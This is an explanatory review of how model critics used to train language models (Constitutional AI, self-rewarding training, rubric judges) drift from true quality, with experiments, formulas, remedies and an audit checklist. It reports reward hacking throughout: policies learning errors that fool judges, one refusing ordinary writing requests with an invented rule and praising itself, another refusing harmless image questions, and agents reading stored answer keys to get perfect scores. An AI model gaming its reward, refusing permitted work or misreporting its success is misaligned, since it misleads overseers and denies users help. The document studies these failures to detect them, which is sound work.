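The Llama 3-8B replication in *Constitution or Collapse?* measured the trained policy against the same model with only ordinary instruction training.

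| Measure | Instruction training only | After Constitutional AI |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 71% | 42% |
| Helpfulness, average | 6.05 | 5.46 |
| Helpfulness, first turn | 6.84 | 6.63 |
| Helpfulness, second turn | 5.28 | 4.28 |

The attack success rate comes from a set of harmful requests, and the helpfulness scores come from MT-Bench, a test with two-turn conversations. The policy became much safer, but it also began to repeat itself, ending some responses with repeated variations of "Have a great day! :)".

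The problem came from the first stage of training, where many of the revisions that Llama wrote for itself contained repeated emojis. These stayed in the fine-tuning data. The policy learned to repeat emojis and went on to repeat whole sentences. The paper attributes the lower helpfulness to refusals, but the repetition may have contributed, since most of the drop came in the second turn, after the policy had written one response.

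This experiment only partly tests a critic that shares the policy's weaknesses. Llama criticized and revised its own responses in the first stage, but GPT-4o, a much stronger model, chose the preference labels in the second. The repetition also came from fine-tuning rather than selection, since fine-tuning teaches a policy to imitate whatever is in the data, whether or not a critic rates it highly. GPT-4o's labels on 5,000 training pairs evidently weren't enough to remove the repetition.

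The paper concludes that only larger models can improve from their own output. That goes well beyond the evidence, since the experiment used one small model and the 2022 experiment differed from it in many ways besides model size.

Zhang's *Collapse-Resistant Constitutional AI for Small Language Models through Synthetic Revision Filtering* followed up on the replication by having GPT-4o-mini remove emojis, repeated sentences and cut-off endings from the revisions, and later from both responses in each preference pair. GPT-4o-mini had instructions to keep the meaning the same and never make a refusal stronger or weaker.

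During training on the cleaned data, the policy's agreement with the preference labels rose from 32% to 68%, and the variety in its word choices fell only slightly. Zhang describes the result as free of collapse, but reports only measurements from training. The project includes tests for repetition, helpfulness and attack success but no reported results from them, so it's still unknown whether the policy stopped repeating itself. Cleaning also removed the repetition from both responses before GPT-4o compared them, so GPT-4o couldn't penalize it.

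### One model as policy and critic

The clearest test of selection comes from Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*. It uses a simple form of self-rewarding training.

Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, wrote four answers to each of 128 grade-school math problems. It then scored each answer from 0 to 1 without being given the correct answer, and a score of at least 0.5 counted as a pass. Zhou paired passing and failing answers to the same problem, trained the model on these pairs with DPO, and ran a second round the same way.

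Zhou deliberately kept the model's accuracy low, because this left plenty of wrong answers for the critic to accept. To do so, Zhou turned off the model's extended reasoning and had it return only a final answer and a brief explanation.

The experiment also had a held-out check, a measure of true quality that is never shown to the critic or used as a reward in training. A program compared the policy's final answers on 1,319 test problems with the correct answers. The results are averages over three runs.

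| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Answers the critic passed | 72% | 94% |
| Answers that were correct | 21% | 20% |
| Gap | 51 points | 74 points |

Judged only by the critic's verdicts, the policy would have seemed close to perfect. In a longer, five-round experiment, the pass rate stayed near 90% and accuracy hardly changed.

#### Evidence for selection

Training was changing the model that did the judging, so the critic might have become more lenient. To test this, Zhou had the original critic judge wrong answers from before and after training. It accepted 65% of the earlier ones and 89% of the later ones, although the number of wrong answers was nearly the same. Since the same critic judged both sets, the increase came from changes in the answers. The wrong answers that passed after training were shorter on average than those that passed before, and they were neatly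 structured with errors in the arithmetic.

A control experiment used the same data and training method but rewarded correct answers instead of the critic's approval. The gap changed by less than one percentage point, and accuracy rose by about three points. Training on the critic's verdicts inflated its results by 14 points in this comparison, while accuracy stayed flat. Together, these two tests make selection the most likely explanation.

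Selection can have a similar effect without any training. In another experiment, a smaller Qwen model wrote 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems and then picked the one it judged best. As the number of candidates rose from 1 to 16, the gap between the critic's pass rate and the true one grew from 20 percentage points to 59. The share of chosen programs that passed hidden tests rose only from 27% to 29%. The same problem could affect any method that samples many responses and keeps the one the critic judges best, as Pace and colleagues did with 64 responses.

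#### The size of the gap

Let $a$ be the policy's true accuracy, $f$ the share of wrong answers that the critic accepts, and $m$ the share of correct answers that it rejects. The critic passes $a(1-m) + (1-a)f$ of all answers. Subtracting the true accuracy gives

$$\text{gap} = (1-a)f - am \;\le\; 1-a.$$

Before training, $a$ was 0.209, $f$ was 0.651 and $m$ was about 0.036. Wrong answers that passed made up 0.515 of all answers and correct answers that failed made up 0.008, so the gap was 0.51. For any critic, simple arithmetic puts the ceiling on the gap at $1-a$, which it reaches if the critic accepts everything. In the experiment, training brought the gap to 0.735, close to the ceiling of 0.791.

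The ceiling also means that the gap can't be large when the policy is usually right:

| Policy and task | Accuracy before training | Ceiling | Gap after training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B model, math without extended reasoning | 20.9% | 79.1 points | 73.5 points | 91% |
| 8B model, math without extended reasoning | 32.0% | 68.0 points | 62.0 points | 93% |
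| 4B model, math with extended reasoning | 83.6% | 16.4 points | 8.6 points | 54% |
| 4B model, questions that invite misconceptions | 89.3% | 10.7 points | −4.1 points | Not reported |

A small gap doesn't prove that the critic is good. With extended reasoning, the gap was only 8.6 points, mostly because few wrong answers remained, and the critic still accepted more than half of them. The same critic could produce a much larger gap if the developer later moves to harder problems.

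#### How general the result is

The critic accepted 65% of wrong answers even before training, so the experiment is strong evidence that training can make a weak critic almost useless, but weaker evidence that a good critic would decline in the same way. The setup is also artificial, because the policy gets only 20% of grade-school problems right as a result of not being allowed to reason, although a policy working on very hard problems could be wrong just as often.

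The effect did not always occur. Zhou repeated the experiment five times with Gemma-3-12B as both policy and critic. In three runs, the pass rate rose from about 65% to between 81% and 86% without any significant change in accuracy, while the other two showed no inflation. Llama-3.1-8B, which accepted only 13% of its own wrong answers at the start, showed a weaker effect. Judges from other model families also accepted many of the wrong answers from the main experiment, so a model's bias toward its own answers does not fully explain the problem.

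### A critic that stayed reliable

Agnihotri and Kapoor found no such decline with their critic, the 27-billion-parameter judge with a trained output layer. They calibrated the critic, froze it, and then trained a 1.7-billion-parameter policy on its scores. Throughout training, they compared those scores with the answer key, which the critic never saw.

Over 100 training steps, the critic's average score stayed 4 to 6 points below the policy's true accuracy. The policy showed no sign of reward hacking, in which a policy raises its reward without getting better at the task. Its accuracy on test problems rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, compared with 76.9% for a policy trained on the answer key and 72.8% for one trained on random rewards. Its answers became about a quarter longer, which can be a warning sign, but so did those of the policy trained on the answer key.

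A second experiment used only the 1,758 training problems that the policy mostly got wrong. It is closer to the self-judging experiment because the policy's accuracy was about as low.

| | Zhou | Agnihotri and Kapoor, hard problems |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Qwen3-4B, without extended reasoning | Qwen3-1.7B, reasoning step by step |
| Critic | The same model | A separate, frozen model about 15 times as large |
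| True accuracy during training | About 20% | About 17% |
| Wrong answers accepted, early in training | 65% | 9–10% |
| Wrong answers accepted, by the end | 91% | 9–10% |
| Reward | Pass or fail, turned into pairs | A probability, with partial credit for correct steps |

The critic became overconfident on the hard problems. On average, it gave answers a 28% chance of being correct, but only 17% were. It still accepted the same small share of wrong answers throughout training. The overconfidence looks like the effect of new prompts, since the researchers had calibrated the critic on problems of mixed difficulty. The policy still improved, reaching 74.1% on the test problems, compared with 75.3% for a policy trained on the answer key, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

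The gap could have been as large as about 80 points in both experiments. On the hard problems, the critic accepted about 9.5% of wrong answers and rejected 35% of correct ones, so the formula gives a gap of only about two points. Low accuracy makes a large gap possible, but the gap grows only if the critic accepts the wrong answers.

Both critics and their policies came from the Qwen family, so a family relationship alone doesn't make a critic exploitable. The trained output layer probably wasn't essential either, because the scores that Agnihotri and Kapoor took from ordinary token probabilities also stayed below true accuracy on the full set of problems. A stronger critic is a more likely explanation, but the experiments differ in too many ways to be sure.

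The positive result warrants caution because it comes from one run with one small policy, covers only mathematics, and used a critic built by the researchers' own company. The researchers acknowledge that much of the benefit may come from a strong model teaching a weak one. A critic copied from the policy has no such advantage. The result therefore shows that a model's judgments can remain a reliable reward, but not that a policy's judgments of its own outputs would.

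In a more controlled comparison, *SeekJudge* (2026) trained the same kind of policy on the same computer tasks with three critics and checked every attempt with a program.

| Critic | Rise in the critic's pass rate | Rise in the program's pass rate | Unconfirmed rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeekJudge | 13.7 points | 9.5 points | 4.2 points |
| CUAJudge | 30.1 points | 5.1 points | 25.0 points |
| OS-Themis | 7.9 points | 5.0 points | 2.9 points |

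The critic whose scores rose fastest produced little more real improvement than the strictest one. A developer who chose a critic by that measure would have picked the worst of the three for this purpose.

Major developers already train models using the models' own judgments. According to Agnihotri and Kapoor, DeepSeek-V4 acts as its own judge during training, guided by written criteria, and Kimi K2 uses a reward based on self-critique. They say neither model's technical report states whether the judge's scores are calibrated.

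### Critics that apply written criteria

A critic in Constitutional AI applies written principles to open-ended responses, which aren't simply right or wrong the way math answers are. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, studied a similar critic. Each prompt had its own list of criteria, and GPT-4o-mini decided which ones a response met. The policy's reward was the weighted share of criteria met. Every 20 training steps, the same critic and a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the policy's responses to a separate set of medical questions, using physician-written criteria.

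Both scores rose at first. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240, then fell, averaging 28.2% over steps 400 to 600. The training critic's score kept rising, to 72%. The stronger judge's score fell much more steeply on science questions, from a peak of 67.5% to about 46%.

The training critic always gave higher scores than the other judge, but a consistent gap can't explain why one score fell while the other rose. A developer who compared the two judges at step 200 and then stopped checking would have concluded that training was going well. Of the experiments here, this one comes closest to showing a critic that is useful at first and misleading later.

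Yang and colleagues suspect that generic criteria are part of the problem. A criterion such as "well-organized" may apply to many prompts, so a policy can meet it by opening every answer with a neat bulleted summary, whatever the summary contains. The principles in a constitution are often just as general. The stock phrases in the 2022 experiment look like a similar shortcut.

High agreement before training doesn't guarantee that a critic's labels will stay reliable either. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained small critics to imitate the verdicts of a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, and then used them to train policies. Among the critics that scored responses without reasoning, the best had an agreement of 0.90 with the larger model, where 1 is perfect. Policies trained on these critics' scores eventually got close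 to the maximum score from them, while the larger model's scores for the same policies fell. A larger critic delayed the fall but didn't prevent it, and neither did a penalty for drifting from the starting model.

Policies trained with critics that reasoned before scoring did very well with gpt-oss-120b, but at least one had learned to fool it. An 8-billion-parameter reasoning critic produced high-scoring policies even though its agreement of 0.89 was no better than that of the best critic without reasoning. Reading the responses of a policy trained with a smaller reasoning critic revealed that it had learned to refuse ordinary writing requests, justify the refusal with an invented rule and praise its own response. This also fooled GPT-4.1, which had no part in the training. On a public test of creative writing, GPT-4.1 preferred this policy's responses to those of a much stronger model about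 90% of the time.

A second model is therefore an unreliable held-out check. A falling score from a stronger judge, as in the experiment by Yang and colleagues, is a useful warning. A rising score is weaker evidence of improvement, because the policy may have learned something that both judges wrongly score highly.

### A judge tuned on a small sample

A check can also overstate the critic's accuracy if the developer used the same examples to tune the critic. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a judge that rated software quality from 1 to 5. After tuning on 15 code directories, it matched the reference rating on 80% of them. With the same instructions, it matched on only 51.9% of the full set of 54. If the full set includes the 15 used for tuning, the judge matched on only about 41% of the rest.

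The fall in agreement comes from new material rather than selection, since no policy was training against the judge. Senior engineers rated only 15 of the directories, and a model tuned to match their ratings rated the other 39. Agreement was therefore measured partly against that model, and some of the disagreements may be its mistakes.

Wahi also reports a clear case of selection, from a system that repeatedly rewrote an agent's instructions to improve its score. The judge was more likely to pass explanations that contained certain technical terms, so the system instructed the agent to use them in every explanation. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent was no better at finding defects. No model's weights changed, so freezing the policy wouldn't have prevented this.

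In another case, a software bug had reversed some of the reference labels. The system then deleted correct rules about tax clauses from the agent's instructions, because following them made the agent disagree with the faulty labels. A held-out check is only useful if its labels are right, and errors in them do more harm once a developer starts choosing changes by how they score on the check.

### Harmlessness and honesty

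Few published experiments track a critic's errors about harmlessness or honesty during training. Most of the evidence comes from mathematics, code and computer tasks, where a program can check the result.

The 2022 experiment included held-out checks for harm, and the policy became steadily less harmful on one of them. But Bai and colleagues didn't report how many of the remaining harmful responses the critic would have accepted. A measure of harm also may not penalize stock phrases or a harsh tone.

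In a more recent experiment on safety, reported in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer harmless questions about images and refuse risky ones. The simplest reward depended only on the form of the response and strongly favored refusals. A much larger model then judged whether the responses were appropriate.

With that reward, the smallest policy learned to refuse harmless questions. The larger model classified 42.6% of the policy's responses as reward hacking, and 48.1% when the data included ambiguous cases. Adding a comparison with reference answers lowered these figures to 25.5% and 30.6%. A policy 16 times as large had a lower rate, 18.3%, with the simplest reward, but more than half of its responses were still worse than before reinforcement learning.

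The rewards followed fixed rules, so this result doesn't test a critic that interprets a constitution. But it resembles the evasiveness that crowdworkers rewarded in Anthropic's earlier assistant. In both cases, refusing was an easy way to score well, and a check that counted only harmful responses would have shown an improvement. The higher figures for ambiguous cases suggest that such errors are most common where safe and unsafe are hardest to tell apart, which is also where a constitution leaves the most to the critic's judgment.

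The closest test for honesty is Zhou's, which used questions that invite misconceptions. The critic's pass rate ended up slightly below the share of truthful answers, which is mildly encouraging, but the policy already answered 89% of the questions truthfully, so there were few errors to reinforce. Truthfulness is also only part of honesty, and comparing answers with a reference wouldn't detect a policy that answers correctly but overstates how sure it is.

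## Reducing shared errors and auditing what remains

If a critic misses the policy's mistakes, the developer can replace it with a better one, either a larger model or one from another company. The developer can also combine several critics, change how the critic works, or add checks that don't depend on a language model.

### A larger critic, or one from another family

In the self-judging experiment, the critic's pass rate rose to 94% while the policy stayed about 20% accurate. Zhou had larger Qwen models and models from two other families judge the policy's answers from before and after training. In the table, "difference" is the share of correct answers that a judge accepted minus the share of wrong answers it accepted. A judge with a difference of zero can't tell correct answers from wrong ones.

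| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, before | Wrong answers accepted, after | Difference, before | Difference, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the same model as the policy | 65% | 91% | 31 points | 6 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 59% | 83% | 36 points | 10 points |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% | 38 points | 17 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% | 27 points | 8 points |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% | 21 points | 5 points |
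| Panel of Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma | 44% | 55% | 31 points | 9 points |

Every judge accepted more wrong answers after training, even though only Qwen3-4B had supplied the reward. The policy had apparently learned to write errors that look right to language models in general. The largest Qwen judge was the best at telling right answers from wrong ones, but it still accepted 77% of the errors. Llama accepted only about 65% of the correct answers, so although it seems stricter, its verdicts carried little information.

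Using a different model family for the critic from the start helped somewhat. With Llama as the critic for a Qwen policy, the gap between the pass rate and true accuracy ended at about 40 points, compared with 61 when the policy judged itself on the same test problems.

On programming tasks, a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters accepted 45% of its own wrong programs. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen accepted 26% of them, while Gemma, a larger model from a different family, accepted 60%. The wording of the instructions also mattered. When Llama picked the best of 16 programs, its pass rate was 11 points below the true rate under strict instructions and 72 points above it under lenient ones.

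Rao and Callison-Burch also found that sending a decision model's doubtful verdicts to more expensive models raised accuracy by only 1.7 points at most over the best single judge. A larger critic is still worth trying, since the 27-billion-parameter judge in Agnihotri and Kapoor's experiment stayed reliable throughout training. But neither a critic's size nor its model family guarantees reliability, so the developer has to test the critic on the policy's recent answers.

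### Several critics at once

Zhou's panel used the strictest possible rule, accepting an answer only if all three members did. After training, it still accepted 55% of the wrong answers in the best of three training runs, and an average of 65% across all three.

The panel did little better than Llama alone, only partly because the judges' errors were correlated. Three independent judges with the same error rates would still have accepted 47% of the wrong answers, because each accepted so many on its own. The panel also rejected more than a third of the correct answers.

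Using the panel as the reward didn't solve the problem either. The policy learned to satisfy all three judges at once, and the share of its wrong answers that the panel accepted rose from 41% to 73%. The share accepted by a Qwen3-14B judge outside the panel rose from 56% to 85%.

#### What averaging leaves behind

A developer could average the critics' scores instead of requiring them all to agree, but *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) shows mathematically that this has a limit. Each critic's score is the response's true quality plus an error that all the critics share and an error of its own. Averaging cancels the separate errors and leaves the shared one. Suppose the advice to wait 24 hours before reporting a missing relative deserves 2 out of 10, and three critics give it 7, 8 and 9. Adding more critics of the same kind would keep the average near 8 instead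 of moving it toward 2.

If $J$ critics each have errors with variance $\sigma^2$, and the average correlation between their errors is $\rho$, then

$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{average error}) = \sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{J-1}{J}\,\rho\right).$$

If the critics' errors have a correlation of 0.4, averaging nine critics cuts the error variance to 47% of that of a single critic. Averaging an unlimited number would cut it only to 40%. A policy trained on the average learns whatever the shared error favors, as *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves for ensembles with a common bias.

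Disagreement among the critics doesn't expose the shared error either. If three critics all give a response 8, it may be a good response they judged correctly or a bad one they all overrate by 6 points. Afrin and Shihab prove that the scores alone can't distinguish these cases without further assumptions, so the developer needs an outside measure of quality. Random mistakes in that measure look exactly like an error all the critics share. Afrin and Shihab therefore suggest two outside measures of different kinds, such as a program that checks the answer and a judge that isn't on the panel.

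#### Nine judges worth two

The variance formula also gives the number of independent critics that would do the same work as a correlated panel:

$$J_{\text{eff}} = \frac{J}{1 + (J-1)\rho}.$$

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how strongly errors correlate among nine models from seven families. For each of 1,000 items, which 100 people had also labeled, the models decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.391, which made the nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. Five judges were already equivalent to 1.96, and no number of judges with that correlation could be equivalent to more than about 2.6.

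The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. If equally accurate judges had made independent errors, their majority vote would have been right about 94% of the time. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. More elaborate ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges, and having the judges reason in writing made their errors more alike.

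Some of these errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, since Kohli treated the most common human answer as correct. But even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges counted for only 2.67 independent judges. On 1,000 preference pairs, a task much closer to Constitutional AI, they counted for 1.99, and the best single judge scored 95.5% to the panel's 92.7%. However, finding the best judge requires trusted labels, so a small panel can be a sensible precaution for a developer who has none.

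#### Several preference models

A developer can also train several preference models on the same labels and average their scores. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues tested this with human labels in *Helping or Herding?* (2023). They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, varying only the random starting point and the sample of training text within each size. They then fine-tuned each model five times.

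Ensembles of separately pretrained preference models worked better than ensembles built from one pretrained model. At the largest size, the researchers used the preference models to pick the best of many summaries. The chosen summary beat an ordinary one 90% of the time when the ensemble's models were pretrained separately, 87.3% when they shared their pretraining, and 85.3% when a single model chose.

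Even the better ensembles rewarded habits that all their members scored highly. About 8% of the answers in the helpfulness data were lists, but after training roughly half of the policy's answers were. Summaries doubled in length and copied more of the original text. A policy rewarded for factual accuracy instead wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers, probably because a vague summary contains fewer claims that could be wrong.

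In Constitutional AI, the members would also all inherit the misconceptions of the critic that labeled their training data.

### Answering before judging

The most effective remedy in Zhou's experiments was to have the critic write down its own answer before making any comparison, and accept the policy's answer only if the two matched. The critic then accepted 1.2% of the wrong answers, even though it could see the policy's answer the whole time. When the instructions instead told the critic to solve each problem itself and reject the policy's answer when unsure, it still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers.

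That test used only 128 problems, so 1.2% is about one answer. But hiding the policy's answer until the critic had finished gave nearly the same rate on the full set of 1,319 problems, and the critic still accepted 97% of the correct answers. Llama improved similarly, accepting 3.5% of the wrong answers when it had to write its own answer first.

#### Why it works

Suppose the policy's answer is wrong and the critic reaches its own answer without being influenced by it. The critic accepts only if the two answers match, and they can match only if the critic's answer is also wrong. Therefore

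$$P(\text{critic accepts} \mid \text{policy is wrong}) \;\le\; 1 - s,$$

where $s$ is the critic's own accuracy on the problems that the policy gets wrong. Zhou puts $s$ at 0.93, so the critic should accept at most 7% of wrong answers. The actual rate is usually lower, because two wrong answers to a math problem often differ. A rate of 71.9% is about ten times the limit, which means that the first version of the critic can't have been solving the problems independently. The policy's answer must have influenced its work.

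The bound is much weaker when the critic and the policy share an error. If the critic solves 93% of all problems but only 40% of those the policy gets wrong, the bound rises to 60%. In the missing-person example, a critic with the same error would first write that the user should wait 24 hours, then accept the policy's matching advice and reject the correct advice. Answering first helps only when the critic can solve the problem itself but might otherwise accept a plausible wrong answer.

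Zhou's setup was favorable in this respect because the policy couldn't reason at length, while the same model solved 93% of the problems as a critic. The policy was limited by its chance to work out the answer, rather than by a lack of knowledge that the critic shared. On programming tasks, having the judge answer first reduced the gap from 38 points to 23 for an 8-billion-parameter judge, but raised it from 59 to 64 for a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong.

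Zhou also used the critic's independent answers as the reward during training. The critic accepted none of about 380 wrong answers over three runs, so the pass rate no longer diverged from the policy's actual accuracy, but that accuracy stayed flat.

#### When there is no single right answer

A matching rule works only when a question has one correct answer. If a user asks for help getting into a neighbor's wifi, a good response might suggest asking for a guest password, explain how to get a cheap connection, or decline. A critic that wrote one of these first and then required a match would reject the others.

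The critic could instead commit to criteria before it reads the responses. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) partly supports this. Small models gave exam answers the same scores as expensive models did when they used a fixed rubric, but without one, scores inflated and the judges agreed less. However, the exams had official answers, which accounted for nearly all of the rubric's effect. A constitution usually supplies no such answer, and Zhou leaves committed criteria for open-ended responses to future work.

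A partial solution is for the critic to judge facts separately from tone and tact. Before reading either response about the missing relative, it could work out when the police will accept a report, then compare the responses with its answer. This should prevent a confident response from swaying the critic on the facts, although the critic would still need to know them.

### Fresh labels on current responses

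Labels on old responses may be a poor guide to scoring new ones. Eisenstein and colleagues' preference models were almost equally accurate on familiar data, but they agreed less about how to rank the policy's responses as training went on.

For example, lists were about equally common among the preferred and rejected answers, so the labels did little to train the preference models to favor them. Yet half of the policy's answers were lists after training. New comparisons at that point between answers with and without lists could have corrected the preference models.

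There's little direct evidence of how much fresh labels help. Bai and colleagues' weekly retraining improved their assistant, but it also added better responses to the data, so the improvement may not be due to fresh labels alone. Fresh labels should help most with unfamiliar styles and prompts. Fresh labels from the same critic repeat its misconceptions, so at least some need to come from people or from a check that can catch errors the critic misses.

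Falling agreement among several preference models is an easily measured sign that the labels are out of date. Stable agreement is less informative, because the models may all make the same errors.

### Checks by tools and tests

A check that runs code or compares an answer with a known result doesn't depend on how convincing the response looks. Wahi recommends that a rejection by such a check always override a model judge. For preference labels, this would mean dropping or reversing a label if the chosen response fails a test that the other one passes. Passing the test wouldn't be enough to justify a label, since a program that runs correctly could still be harmful.

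Simple checks can also catch failures in the labeling software. In one of Wahi's early prototypes, a system for improving a judge's instructions replaced the whole scoring rubric with a placeholder. The judge then returned text without ratings, and the software filled in a default of 3 out of 5. Because 3 was closer to the typical human rating than the judge's earlier scores were, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system adopted the placeholder, which a check for missing ratings would have prevented.

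The policy and the critic must not have access to the test answers. Some of Wahi's agents scored 100% by reading stored answer keys, although their true success rate was 68%. Wahi therefore includes "canary" cases that no agent can pass honestly, so a perfect score is evidence of cheating.

Wahi's system also raises a warning when the score on training cases rises but the score on held-out cases doesn't. In Zhou's experiment, this rule would have triggered a warning at the first measurement after training. The held-out set must be large enough for a reliable comparison. At 20% accuracy, the margin of error is about 2 percentage points with 1,319 problems and about 7 with 128.

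Few constitutional principles are easy to test with a program. A program can check whether code works or a cited document exists, but not whether a refusal is condescending. It can still measure response length and count refusals, lists and repeated phrases. A sudden increase in any of these is a good reason for a person to read some of the responses, though it doesn't prove that they are worse.

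### Human audit of the pairs the critic accepts

Review procedures often send people the cases that look most doubtful. In *AURA*, for example, Zhang and Hung (2026) prioritize uncertain comparisons when choosing which of a judge's decisions people should verify. But Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) warn in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* that this practice can underrepresent errors among confident answers.

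In the earlier invented example with 10,000 pairs, reviewing every pair the critic was unsure about would find none of the 720 confident errors in its blind spot. A random sample of 59 of the 6,800 pairs it was confident about would contain about six of these errors on average, and almost certainly at least one.

*JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports the share of a judge's errors made at a confidence of 0.9 or more, which is a useful figure for this purpose. In the invented example, the critic was confident about 1,020 of its 2,190 errors, or 47%.

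#### How many pairs to check

If a share $p$ of the confident labels is wrong, the chance that a random sample of $n$ pairs contains at least one error is $1-(1-p)^n$. For this chance to be at least $C$, the sample size must be at least

$$n = \frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln(1-p)}.$$

With 5% of labels wrong and a target of 95%, this gives 58.4, so the developer needs 59 pairs. The trade magazine Quality Digest gives the same figure for factory inspection. If 59 samples contain no failures, the inspector can be 95% confident that at least 95% of the products are good.

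Finding no errors in a small sample can be falsely reassuring. In *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency*, a 2026 study of clinical trial documents, people reviewed the 40 items on which a model was least confident and 24 others chosen at random. They agreed with the model on 35 of the 40 and on all 24 of the others. Agreement on all 24 random items can rule out an error rate above about 12%, but not one of 5% or 10%.

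Estimating the error rate takes a much larger sample than detecting one error. For a margin of error $m$ at 95% confidence, the usual approximation is

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{m^2}.$$

The developer needs 1,825 pairs to estimate a rate of about 5% to within one percentage point, or 457 pairs for a margin of two points.

| Share of labels that are wrong | Pairs for a 95% chance of finding an error | Pairs to estimate the rate within one point |
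|---|---|---|
| 2% | 149 | 753 |
| 5% | 59 | 1,825 |
| 10% | 29 | 3,458 |
| 20% | 14 | 6,147 |

At the $1.30 per label that Banerjee and colleagues estimated, 59 pairs cost about $77 and 1,825 cost about $2,370. Experts would cost more.

A random sample can easily miss a narrow blind spot. If one misconception affects 0.5% of the confident pairs, the sample needs 598 pairs to have a 95% chance of including an example. The developer should therefore check extra pairs on subjects where a popular misconception could do harm, such as medicine and law, but exclude them from the overall estimate because they aren't a random sample.

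#### Dividing the audit by confidence

To audit a model's answers, Choi and colleagues sort them into bands by the model's confidence, check a random sample from each band, and weight each band's result by the number of answers in the band. The resulting estimate is sound even if the confidence is badly calibrated.

A test on exam questions with known answers used 200 labels to estimate GPT-5.5's accuracy. The typical error was 2.46 percentage points when the labels were divided among confidence bands in proportion to each band's size, and 4.56 points when every band got the same number. A plain random sample of 200 would have a typical error of about 2.8 points, so splitting the labels equally was worse than ignoring confidence.

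Suppose the developer in the invented example can review 200 pairs and takes 180 from the unsure group and 20 from the confident one. A typical audit would find 66 errors in the first group and 3 in the second. The raw error rate would be 34.5%, when the true rate is 21.9%. Weighting each group's error rate by the group's size would correct this, but with only 20 confident pairs, the estimate for that group would be accurate only to within about 16 points. Checking 136 confident pairs and 64 unsure ones would narrow that to about 6 points.

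#### Using a second model to extend the audit

A second model can judge far more items than people can, and a smaller human sample can then correct its results. If the model accepts a share $s$ of correct answers, a share $\alpha$ of wrong ones and a share $q$ overall, the true accuracy is

$$\theta = \frac{q-\alpha}{s-\alpha}.$$

This works badly when the model can't distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. After training in Zhou's experiment, $s-\alpha$ was only 0.06 for the policy's own model, so a one-point error in the measured pass rate would move the estimate by about 17 points. Choi and colleagues tested 56 pairings of a model with a judge on the same exam questions, and even under ideal conditions only 6 needed fewer human labels than a plain random audit.

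*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) reduces this problem by using the human labels to limit the plausible range of the judge's error rates. With separate estimates for different levels of judge confidence, the method had up to about 30% lower mean squared error than the best alternative tested. The improvement was largest when human labels were scarce. The human-labeled responses must come from the same model as the rest, so the developer needs a new sample after the policy changes.

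#### What the reviewers should do

Reviewers should make their own choice before they see the critic's verdict, since a confident verdict could influence them much as the policy's answers influenced Zhou's critic. They should also look up factual claims, because they may make the same errors as the models.

Auditors should mark the errors in each response as well as choose the better one. If both responses wrongly recommend waiting 24 hours, an audit that checks only the labels could count the pair as correct.

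### A checklist for a training run

- Record the critic's lineage: its pretrained model, its later training data, and any model that wrote or labeled that data. Note whether it shares any of these with the policy, and keep the exact wording of its instructions.
- Before training, have people mark responses from the current policy. Measure the share of bad responses that the critic accepts and the share of good ones that it rejects. Check at least 59 random pairs that it labeled confidently, and more if the error rate itself matters. Set the highest acceptable error rate now.
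- During training, compare the critic's scores with a held-out check on the same responses. Audit a new random sample of confident pairs after each round, and count refusals, response lengths, lists and repeated phrases.
- Stop the run if the critic's scores rise over two checks in a row while the held-out measure stays flat, or as soon as that measure falls by more than its margin of error. Also stop if the audit finds an error rate above the limit or several confident errors on the same subject. Return to the last version that passed and correct the labels before training again.
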